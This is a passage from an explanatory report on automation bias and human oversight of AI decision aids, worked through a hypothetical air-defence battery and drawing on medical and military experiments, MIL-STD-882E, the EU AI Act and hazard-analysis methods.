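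*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports separately on cases where the AI was wrong. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of them could see diagnoses suggested by an AI assistant. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not. The 55.8% figure alone would therefore greatly overstate the AI's effect, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The paper lists the assistant's manufacturer among its author affiliations. The assistant's language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are well behind today's, which affects *e* more directly than *a*.

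Results for treatment decisions are similar. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using descriptions of real cases. The main analysis covered AI predictions that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful, about 89% of which were wrong. On these, clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% with the AI. With the AI, they gave more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones.

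The next table expresses the results of three of these experiments in the formula's terms. Each cell gives the percentage of wrong decisions, first without the aid and then with it.

| Decision | AI right (the second figure is *h*) | AI wrong (the second figure is *a*) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, harmless tracks (invented) | 1% → 0.1% | 25% → 40% |
| Eardrums, Hedman and colleagues | 33% → 17% | 59% → 75% |
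| Dangerous emails, Bono | 18% → 12% | 17% → 46% |
| Harmless emails, Bono | 35% → 14% | 48% → 54% |
| Treatments, Jabbour and colleagues | – | 38% → 50% |

The 40% invented for *a* in the battery example is lower than any of these measurements. The example's *h* of 0.1% is more than a hundred times lower than the measurements, which would be realistic only if most harmless aircraft are easy to recognise.

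The defence experiment is closest to the officer's task but doesn't measure *a* directly. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, gave a first answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer.

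The main comparison used the easier aircraft, which participants could check against a guide. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that wrong AI advice made cadets switch to the wrong answer in 8.3% of trials and members of the public in 18.2%. These figures leave out people who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong, so *a* would be higher. The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. The two groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

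The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This would matter for *h*, but the figure probably includes people who had agreed with the advice all along, because it is based on about as many trials as one would expect if all the easier trials with AI advice were counted, not just those where the advice contradicted the first answer.

### Lowering the chance that people follow a wrong label

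Training people about AI does not seem to be enough to keep faulty information from causing wrong decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The group given correct recommendations scored 84.9%, while the group given recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only those three cases, the drop on them averaged about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how the physicians would have done alone.

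In a similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of the 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The paper calls this display a nudge, but the ratings came from three other language models, so they also gave physicians new information about which recommendations might be wrong. This second opinion may explain more of the gain than any psychological effect. If so, a second source of identification would probably help the battery more than a general reminder that the aid makes mistakes.

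Designers could also hide labels that are probably wrong. This would bring *a* down to the unaided 25% if people then decided as they would have alone, as designers often assume. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by replacing the potentially harmful predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". Accuracy rose from 50% to 55%. Clinicians alone reached 62%, but the difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. Unnecessary treatments fell to about the unaided level, but clinicians still missed 42% of necessary ones, compared with 31% alone. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition. An officer could similarly assume that an unlabelled track is harmless, so hiding doubtful labels could reduce H-1 and worsen H-2.

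### From the laboratory to the trained operator

Wrong advice misleads experienced people too. The best-known older evidence is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with a simulated AI. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In the eardrum experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 20 points among physicians with at least 11 years' experience and by 18 points among students. The experienced physicians still did better, but only because they started from a higher level.

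A study in a more realistic setting found more encouraging results. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive-care physicians choose drug doses for patients with sepsis in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe AI recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

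An *a* of 17% is probably too optimistic for the battery. The unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. Eye-tracking of 19 physicians also suggested that they looked back at the patient's chart or monitor no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. General medical knowledge may be enough to reject an extreme dose, but the officer could spot the wrong mark caused by the outdated map only by checking another source.

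The aids in these experiments also err far more often than a good aid would. The advice was wrong in 14% of the eardrum scores, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the recommendations given to one group of physicians in Pakistan. An officer who has seen thousands of correct labels may be less alert than any of these participants. But an officer's mistake could kill people, while the cadets took part for a small amount of course credit. These differences push *a* in opposite directions, and the experiments don't show which matters more.

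*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias also appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Telephoning air traffic control from the battery would take extra effort too.

Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 38 of 560 assisted assessments, or 7%, they gave up a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. The rate stayed about the same under time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth. An officer's choice is closer to yes or no, so the same pressure might instead lead to more wrong engagements. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint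 binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) estimated operators' rates of correct and false alarms separately for each level of workload in a simulated combat control room, and the same method could test this. The battery similarly needs separate values of *a* for an officer with a minute to check a track and an officer with 15 seconds.

Records from real workplaces avoid some of these problems, but they may not show which decisions were correct. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working security operations centre. Analysts overruled its verdict outright on seven alerts, one of which was a clear AI error, so they did not follow it blindly. But comparing verdicts can't reveal alerts on which the analyst and the AI made the same mistake, which are the cases that *a* counts. Finding them requires somebody to establish the right answer independently.

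The battery's project would therefore need its own trial, with trained officers and realistic workloads. A trial with 1,000 harmless tracks would produce only 20 wrong labels. If officers acted on 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval for *a* would run from about 19% to 64%, or between 4 and 13 wrong engagements per 1,000 harmless tracks, even if every decision were independent. Planting extra errors would narrow the range, but planting them on randomly chosen tracks would remove the shared difficulty, as it did in the email experiment. It would be better to collect tracks that the aid has actually mislabelled and show them to officers who have not seen them before.

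### Human reliability analysis

Analysts often need an estimate before a trial is possible. Human reliability analysis provides one by taking a standard error probability for a type of task and adjusting it for the conditions. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, explain that THERP, an influential early method, was published in full in 1983 for nuclear control rooms. Analysts still use its numbers in many other industries.

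Performance-shaping factors are conditions that raise or lower the probability of an error, such as time pressure, training and the quality of the screen. Suppose the standard probability is 1%, which Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, lists as typical for a trained person without stress. If time pressure makes errors five times as likely, a cluttered screen doubles them and good training halves them, the probability becomes 1% × 5 × 2 × 0.5 = 5%. These multipliers are invented, but several established methods use a similar calculation.

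Wen describes a more recent method, IDHEAS, which groups 20 such factors into the environment, the system, the personnel and the task. An analyst at the battery would first describe the scenario and define the human failure, such as authorising fire at an airliner that the aid has marked hostile. The analyst would then find the critical tasks in that decision and compare the time available with the time needed. Next, the analyst would work out which mental steps could fail, such as noticing that the route data are old, and estimate a probability from the factors. Finally, the analyst would adjust this probability for dependency and state the uncertainty.

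The adjustment for dependency is especially important with an AI aid. Wen also uses layer of protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry that multiplies the frequency of an initial failure by the chance that each safeguard fails. Treating the 20 wrong labels as initial failures and the officer as a safeguard that fails 1% of the time gives 0.2 wrong engagements instead of 8. Wen adds a Bayesian network, in which the probability of one event can depend on another. Such a network can include *a*, but *a* still needs a value, which Wen notes usually comes from expert knowledge. Wen's study concentrates on conventional control systems, such as alarms and emergency shutdowns, which it counts as AI.

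Skogstad and colleagues discuss how existing methods could accommodate newer AI. An analyst could account for the AI under the human-machine interface, task complexity or training factors, or under teamwork if people come to treat it more like a colleague. But the existing values weren't set with AI in mind, so the researchers would prefer new task types and factors. They also warn that a system that keeps learning can quickly make the analysis outdated, and that analysts may be too optimistic about how well people who rarely act will perform when they must suddenly take over.

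A single multiplier also poorly describes an aid that usually helps but occasionally misleads. The battery's aid reduces wrong engagements from 15 to 9, so an analyst could enter it as a factor of 0.6. That factor would be correct on average but hide the rise from 25% to 40% on the tracks that the aid mislabels. Separate tasks for "decide with a correct label" and "decide with a wrong label" would keep the two effects apart.

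### Whether human error should have a probability

Leveson objects to estimating rates of human error at all. In her view, what people do depends on the system's design and their situation, so their errors are not random events like the failure of a worn part. People also change how they work, so a rate measured last year may no longer apply. New technology changes the task itself, which makes data from the old task of little use for the new one. She also worries that analysts who need numbers will neglect causes they can't quantify, such as a flawed requirement.

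Practitioners can reply that their methods already take context into account. Skogstad and colleagues stress that human reliability analysis generally considers how conditions affect performance, which is the purpose of performance-shaping factors. A project that refuses to estimate also has to decide what to improve, so it will rely on estimates that nobody has written down or checked. However, Skogstad and colleagues suggest that AI may be a reason to move to newer methods that simulate how a situation develops, and they don't claim that the present ones are good enough.

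The experiments support much of Leveson's objection. In medicine alone, *a* was about 17% for extreme drug doses and 75% for photographs of eardrums. With the battery's 20 wrong labels, those values would give about 3 or 15 wrong engagements. Nobody should use a figure from another task to claim that the battery is safe enough.

This uncertainty can affect comparisons less than predictions. Anywhere in that range, wrong labels cause more than one wrong engagement, while only one occurs despite a correct label, so wrong labels deserve attention first. Whether to improve the model or the check depends on *a*. If nothing else changes, halving *e* prevents more wrong engagements when *a* is below 50%, and lowering *a* to 25% prevents more when *a* is above 50%. The project would have to measure *a* for its own officers to choose between them.

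## Turning the findings into safety requirements and testing them

Once a project team has measured *a*, the chance that an officer acts on a wrong label, it can decide whether to improve the model or the check. But the team can't give a contractor "lower *a*" as a requirement. The engineers, the trainers and the battery's commanders each need to know what they must provide, and an inspector needs tests that the result could fail.

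### From one scenario to five requirements

An officer can't obey the constraint for U-2 (wrong target) without help, and the loss scenarios show what kind of help.

In the scenario with the outdated map, nobody at the battery adds the new air route to the map, so the aid marks an airliner as hostile. The officer checks the mark against the same map, which does not show when it was last updated, and takes the agreement as confirmation.

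Each link in this chain can be broken, usually by a different person. The analyst therefore writes a requirement for each link, decides whom or what it applies to, and adds a threshold. The thresholds here are invented.

| Applies to | Requirement | Test | Link it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A duty clerk must confirm the route with air traffic control every 30 minutes and enter any change before it takes effect | Inspectors arrange 30 surprise changes across all shifts, and the clerk enters every one in time | Nobody updates the map |
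| AI | The aid must ignore route data that nobody has confirmed for more than 30 minutes | Engineers replay 1,000 airliner tracks with an old map, and the aid marks no more than 20 hostile, its normal rate | The aid relies on the old route |
| Interface | The screen must show beside each mark when the clerk last confirmed the route | Asked without warning in a simulator, at least 19 of 20 officers know whether the data are current | Nothing shows the map's age |
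| Operator's task | Before authorising, the officer must get an identification from air traffic control, which uses its own radar and flight plans | With two tracks waiting, officers complete at least 95 of 100 checks within 25 seconds each | The officer checks the mark against the same map |
| Training | Officers must learn to recognise when the aid and the map could share an error | 29 officers meet the scenario for the first time in a simulator, and none authorises fire at the airliner | The officer takes agreement as confirmation |

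All five requirements trace back through U-2 to H-1 (fire endangers a harmless aircraft) and L-1. Recording this will show why the telephone call is there if somebody later proposes dropping it to save time. The requirements also compensate for one another's failures. If the clerk misses a change just after confirming the route, the map could be wrong for 30 minutes while the screen shows it as current, and only the officer's call would reveal the mistake.

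The analyst then checks the requirements against H-2, a hostile aircraft getting close enough to attack. An aid that ignores its route data may mark more attackers "unknown", and each call to air traffic control takes up to 25 of the officer's 60 seconds. The trials therefore need to include attackers as well as airliners, and to limit how many attackers the officer engages too late. Air-defence command must also decide what the officer does if air traffic control doesn't answer, because that choice trades one hazard against the other.

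### Remedies in order of preference

Most of these requirements still depend on people acting correctly. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, lists remedies in order of decreasing effectiveness and calls for projects to start with the most effective.

| Order | Kind of remedy | Example for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design that removes the hazard | Keep airliners out of missile range while the battery is active |
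| 2 | Change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe | Send route changes directly from air traffic control to the map |
| 3 | Add an engineered safeguard | Make the fire-control computer refuse to fire into the current air route |
| 4 | Warn people | Sound an alarm when the route data are out of date |
| 5 | Use signs, procedures, training or protective equipment | Teach officers to call air traffic control |

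Under the standard, projects should avoid relying on the fifth kind alone where an accident could kill or permanently disable someone. They also can't record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings, however good.

By this ranking, a direct data link is better than a clerk, and a computer that blocks firing is better than an alarm. The computer would have to get the route from air traffic control, because if it used the battery's own map, it would make the same error as the aid. Blocking fire could also worsen H-2, because an attacker could avoid the missiles by flying along the air route. The project might therefore let air-defence command override the block, but the safeguard would then again depend partly on a person.

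### Why "the operator shall verify the output" fails

An instruction to verify the aid's output should not replace these requirements. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that human supervisors of automation are often ineffective because they confuse its modes, depend on it, tire of alarms or lose skills they no longer practise. Yet people often propose human intervention as the solution to bad AI behaviour, they observe. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully.

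Even an alert and skilled officer may lack the time, since 60 seconds allow only two 25-second checks. A presentation from AFIT, the US Air Force Institute of Technology, says that a person can't be "in the loop" for a single decision while AI speeds up that decision. It suggests that people make the final identification themselves and only supervise the sensors and the AI's recommendation. At the battery, the time saved should therefore come from the aid's part of the work. If the aid settled on a mark in 5 seconds instead of 20, the officer would have 75 seconds, enough for a third check.

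The officer may also lack independent evidence. In the outdated-map scenario, the officer verified the mark, but against the map that had caused the error. That check would satisfy a requirement worded only as "verify." A useful requirement specifies the evidence, its source and the time allowed for the check. If the project team can't provide the evidence or the time, it shouldn't count the officer as a safeguard.

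### How MIL-STD-882 grades software

MIL-STD-882E rates software by combining the severity of the possible accident with the degree of control the software has. The resulting software criticality index runs from 1 to 5, and software rated 1 needs the most work. The last column of the table gives the index for accidents that could kill someone. The standard doesn't use the probability of failure, as engineers might for a valve, because most software is specific to one application and past failures can't establish how likely it is to fail. For a valve, engineers can often estimate the failure rate from records of similar valves.

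| Control category | Software that commands equipment | Software that only informs people | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nobody can detect a problem and step in safely | – | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | An independent safeguard has time to step in | The operator must immediately take a predetermined action | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the command, and there are independent safeguards | People use the information for critical decisions, and there are several independent safeguards | 2 |
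| 4. Influential | – | People use the information, but need not act to avoid an accident | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | No control over anything that affects safety | No information that affects safety | 5 |

Index 1 requires analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, together with in-depth safety testing. Index 2 leaves out the code, and index 3 also leaves out the design.

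The right category for the battery's aid is debatable. In normal mode no missile flies unless the officer acts, so a developer could argue that no action is needed to avoid shooting down an airliner. That would put the aid in category 4, with index 3. But the officer must act quickly to stop an attacker, which is closer to category 2. An assessor might answer that an enemy attack is a failed mission, not an accident. Even then, category 4 seems too lenient. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), who work on US Navy systems, conclude in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that category 3 is the safest category possible for software that supplies safety-critical information where a failure could be catastrophic.

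Category 3 requires several independent safeguards, which the battery doesn't have while its aid and its officer use the same map. The present design is therefore most defensibly graded category 2, index 1. With a direct link to air traffic control and a computer that refuses to fire into the air route, the project could argue for category 3, index 2. The mass-attack mode, in which the battery fires unless the officer objects within ten seconds, would stay at index 1. It probably belongs in category 1, because a proper check takes 25 seconds and the officer can't usefully intervene in ten.

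Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards think it would probably be impossible to complete the analysis that index 1 requires for a trained model whose failure could be catastrophic. If a project leaves that analysis unfinished, it has to record a high risk, and its manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Nagy and colleagues recommend reducing the software's autonomy until it qualifies for category 3.

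This gives projects an awkward incentive to add an "approve" button, which may reduce the analysis they have to do even if the person approves nearly everything. With the invented *a* of 40%, the officer fails as a safeguard on four wrong labels in ten. It would be more sensible to count a person as a safeguard only after a trial has shown how many wrong outputs people catch.

The current edition is MIL-STD-882E, from May 2012, with Change 1 from September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that Change 1 added civilian harm to the definitions and to the requirements a project must identify, and lists no changes to the software tables. That addition came from a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for safety reviews to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*,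 reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but a revision F still needed approval. A supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026), dated 1 May, still cites 882E.

### The European rule on human oversight

The EU AI Act (2024) does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the battery. It classes many civilian decision aids as high-risk, including some used in medicine and recruitment. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,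 training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Knowing about automation bias is weak protection, since people can still follow wrong advice. A provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, which would be the fifth kind of remedy in the American ranking. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if both look at the same blurred photograph, their judgements rest on the same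 evidence.

### Requirements for a breast-screening robot

Stefanakos and colleagues carried out the full process, from identifying hazards to deriving requirements, for their robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. They first worked with radiographers, engineers and a spinal injuries charity to draw the procedure as a diagram with eight main stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They also wrote 19 requirements before the hazard analysis, so readers can see what the analysis changed.

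The team first used Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), the version of HAZOP with five guide words, and applied the words to each step of the diagram. For example, "early" at the X-ray step means an exposure before the patient and the robot's arms are still, which may spoil the image and require a second dose of radiation. "Commission" at the release step means that the robot lets go while the patient is still leaning on it.

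The second technique, STPA, covered only what people might do wrong and listed radiographers and patients separately. A radiographer who trusts the automation too much might accept its reading of the patient's posture before the patient has settled. A frightened patient might move suddenly or not tell anyone about the pain. The researchers also listed seven errors that could occur at any stage, such as misreading the system's status.

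The analysis changed all 19 requirements and added eight. The table shows three of the changes and one addition.

| Before the analysis | After the analysis |
|---|---|
| Respond to the radiographer's commands in under one second | Carry out a command only once all safety conditions hold, and measure the response time from then |
| Help the patient hold a posture to within 5 mm | Do so only after the posture has been stable for a minimum time, and pause if it becomes unstable |
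| Keep the posture accurate during X-rays | Allow an X-ray only when the posture is stable, the robot's arms are still and the patient is ready |
| – | Show clearly when an automated decision is provisional, unstable or awaiting confirmation |

Before the first change, a robot that fully met the requirement would have obeyed a premature command within a second, which could have hurt the patient even though nothing had failed.

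The paper attributes 13 of the 27 final requirements to SHARD alone, 7 to STPA alone and 7 to both. This suggests that using both techniques was worthwhile, although it doesn't show that either would have missed what the other found. The team left technical faults out of the STPA because SHARD had already covered them.

Several of the new requirements aren't testable yet. For example, they require the posture to be stable for a "minimum" time without giving a number. The new requirements also add confirmations, and a radiographer who has to confirm many harmless steps may start doing so automatically. The paper lists alert fatigue as a cause of skipped warnings. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from a modelled procedure and expert judgement, and they plan usability studies, simulations and eventually clinical trials.

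### What each member must observe, predict and direct

Interdependence Analysis starts from what team members need from one another to do the work, whereas hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) adapts the method for the officials who certify US Navy weapons.

The analyst divides the work into tasks and subtasks, then lists the capacities each one requires, such as recognising a person. The analyst then colour-codes how well each team member could perform each capacity. Green means the member can do it, yellow means they can but not with perfect reliability, orange means they have some ability but not enough, and red means they have none. The colours show where the team has more than one way to succeed and where it depends on a single member.

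The analyst then works out what team members need in order to support each other. Each member must be able to observe what a teammate is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary. Each of these needs can become a requirement.

In Nagy and Miller's invented example, two robots deliver hazardous packages, and giving one to the wrong person would be catastrophic. A robot uses computer vision to recognise the recipient. The user can look at the recipient through the interface, cancel the delivery, take manual control or switch to a method that does not use machine learning. Nagy and Miller argue that such options reduce the software's autonomy, and therefore the need to check its code, which would be impractical. They also warn that giving the user final approval is meaningless if the user doesn't know enough to make the decision.

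The same analysis could cover the capacity to know where the air route is now, which the battery needs. Air traffic control would be green. The aid and the officer would both be orange, because each has only the battery's map. The colours would make it obvious that the battery depends on air traffic control for this capacity.

- *Observe:* the officer must see how old the route data are, and the aid must receive any identification the officer gets by telephone.
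- *Predict:* the officer must know that the aid treats aircraft outside the displayed route as more suspicious.
- *Direct:* the officer must be able to make the aid reassess a track without the route data.

The last of these is not among the five requirements derived from the scenario. If the mark changed from "hostile, 87%" to "unknown" without the route data, the officer would know how much the mark depended on the map.

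The robot example is less convincing as evidence that the technique makes a system safer. The answer in nearly every row of its table is the interface, and the paper reports no trial of whether users would notice a problem in time. Nagy and Miller also suggest that proper training can deal with users who enter wrong data, although the military standard ranks training last. They don't claim to have solved how to certify machine learning. They think the technique gives certifiers more detailed questions to ask, and suggest that the Navy might require such an analysis before it certifies a system.

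### Measured effects of remedies

A clear, testable requirement can still fail to help. For example, one popular remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Everyone in the Swedish eardrum experiment did this, but when the advice was wrong, they still abandoned 54% of their correct answers. Participants in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft identification experiment also answered first, and wrong AI advice still made some of them switch. Answering first therefore doesn't prevent induced errors, but neither experiment shows how people would have done without it.

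*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) made that comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the formula's terms, this remedy could lower *a* but raise *h*, the chance of a wrong decision when the AI is right. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task, which is encouraging for a battery with 60 seconds to spare.

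*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice: having them decide first, making them wait for the AI's answer, or showing it only when they asked. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Officers who dislike a safeguard may find ways around it, so a one-afternoon trial could overstate its benefit.

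Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that displaying the AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not make their final decisions more accurate, possibly because they had too little knowledge that the model lacked. At the battery, the displayed confidence could do harm because the aid calculated its 87% from the outdated map.

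Explanations can fail in a similar way. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

In the medical trials described earlier, withholding potentially harmful predictions also helped clinicians only a little, and AI training did not stop physicians from following wrong advice. Ratings from other language models seemed to help more, and they were the only one of these remedies that supplied new information about which advice might be wrong. This is too little evidence for a general rule, but it favours spending the battery's money on the link to air traffic control before adding another warning on the screen.

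### Testing with faulty outputs and simulated people

The training requirement calls for 29 officers because, if officers fell for the outdated map 10% of the time, the chance that all 29 would avoid the mistake would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. So if none of the 29 authorises fire, the project can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 5% would take 59 officers without a mistake. Each officer can take part only once, because the fault would not be a surprise the second time, so a small force may not have enough people for a stricter test.

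Most of the simulator runs also have to be uneventful, because officers who expect a trap in every run will check more carefully than they would on duty. The runs should include correct marks on real attackers, since an officer who refuses every engagement would pass the airliner test. The faulty outputs should come from the table of faulty labels, so that the trial covers late and missing marks as well as wrong ones.

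Tests with simulated people can cover far more combinations than tests with officers. Chambers and colleagues developed HIFuzz, which uses simulated people, after one of their drones left its route and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had not set what the drone should do if it crossed the mission boundary, had left the throttle too high, and reacted late. Chambers and colleagues call it short-sighted to blame the operator for such accidents, and HIFuzz is meant to find the design weaknesses that make mistakes dangerous.

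Each HIFuzz test specifies a mission, the weather, a person's role, the control device, and which actions to take and when. Timing matters because the same action can be harmless in one flight mode and dangerous in another. For example, a simulated pilot pushes the throttle up during take-off and then changes the flight mode in the air. A test is invalid if the drone never reaches the state in which an action should occur. A valid test passes if the drone completes its mission without deviating from it.

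At the first level, researchers can run large numbers of tests with simulated people. They then move a selection of these tests to the second level, where they can also study how well real people understand what a simulated drone is doing. Before the third level, which uses real flights, the team holds a safety review and decides which tests are safe enough to try outdoors. Real flights add difficulties such as the sun's glare and concern for people's safety.

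For the battery, first-level tests could try thousands of combinations of wrong track numbers, late cancellations and changing marks. They could show, for example, that a cancellation has no effect if it arrives while the computer is switching launchers. They couldn't measure *a*, because a simulated officer follows wrong labels as often as the programmer decided. Measuring *a* requires real officers, at the second level. At the third level, the officers could track real aircraft with no missiles loaded.

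### Monitoring acceptance rates in service

People change how they use an aid as they get used to it, so testing it before delivery isn't enough. The battery can record how often officers agree with a "hostile" mark, including on days when nobody intends to fire, and compare that rate with the share of those marks that later prove correct.

In the earlier example of an aid with 98.9% accuracy, only 9 of its 19 hostile marks were correct. If officers agreed with 15 of the 19, at least 6 of those agreements were wrong, so a high acceptance rate can reveal a problem. But officers who agreed with exactly 9 marks could have chosen the wrong 9, so a moderate rate doesn't rule one out. Someone also has to establish what each aircraft really was, which is fairly easy for airliners because of their flight records.

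Response times can also be a warning sign. If a proper check takes 25 seconds and officers accept most marks after 3, they are probably not checking. A project could decide in advance when to investigate, for example whenever the acceptance rate exceeds the share of correct marks by ten percentage points in a month. Without a threshold like this, people can easily explain away each small rise.

Updating the aid makes the old figures less useful. Nagy and Miller recommend that the Navy not send new training data to units on operations for now, and that its safety certifiers re-examine every update. They describe a ship whose poor connection repeatedly interrupts a download, leaving the crew with a damaged file that appears complete. They also suggest special follow-up with users during the first years of service. Under MIL-STD-882E, if experience in service reveals a new hazard or a higher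 risk than expected, the responsible authority must formally accept the revised risk. For the battery, each update should at least require replaying the airliner tracks and repeating the simulator trial with officers who have not seen the scenario.

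## Deciding whether the person, the AI or the design failed

Suppose the battery enters service before anyone has fixed its outdated map. The aid and the officer both misidentify an airliner on the new air route as an attacker, and the battery shoots it down. An investigator can easily confuse three questions about this accident: what caused it, who violated a requirement, and who deserves blame.

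The officer's authorisation, the aid's mark and the old map all helped cause the accident, since the airliner would probably have survived if any one of them had been absent. But perhaps nobody violated a requirement. The aid used the map it had, the officer followed the procedure, and entering route changes was nobody's job. If anyone deserves blame, it may be a commander far from the battery who put it into service without assigning that job.

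In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish between a person's duties, actual influence on the outcome, legal liability and moral responsibility. They warn that the law may hold people fully responsible for outcomes they hardly influenced. Members of the public also seem to judge cause and blame separately. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI as more of a cause than a human (73 against 60 on average) but blamed the two about equally (65 against 62). How they divided the blame depended heavily on the version of the scenario they read.

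### Five tests, in order

An investigator who works through the following tests in order will know what the officer saw before judging what the officer did.

1. *Was the information faulty when the machine supplied it?* The investigator finds the point where the information reached the person and traces any fault upstream from there, as in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. This requires a recording of the screen at that moment, because the aid may have revised the mark since.

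2. *Did the AI breach its requirement, or stay within its accepted error rate?* Suppose the battery's contract accepts up to 20 wrong "hostile" marks per 1,000 harmless tracks. A single wrong mark is then no breach, and even 25 in 1,000 would be weak evidence of one, since an aid that exactly met the limit would do that badly in roughly one batch out of six. If the AI met its requirement, the requirement itself may be at fault, as it was for the railway software that missed a child's hand.

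3. *Did the person have the time, evidence and authority to notice the fault and act on it?* According to van Diggelen and colleagues, a designer who leaves a moral decision to someone without enough time or information has set an impossible task, and that person becomes a scapegoat for the design. Douer and Meyer add the problem of authority, since an organisation can give people a duty without the power to carry it out.

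4. *Would the person have made the same mistake unaided?* Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count it as harm when a person who decides correctly alone would have decided wrongly with the aid. They also describe an earlier definition by Richens and colleagues, which starts from the decision the person made with the aid and compares it with what the same person would have decided alone. This version suits an investigator, who always starts from a decision that somebody has already made, and it matches the idea of an induced error.

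5. *Who set these conditions?* MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against "root cause seduction", the comforting assumption that an accident has one root cause. Investigators who make it usually settle on operator error or a technical failure, and the same accident happens again. The investigator should therefore continue up the control structure to the people who accepted the error rate, chose the map and decided how many tracks one officer would handle.

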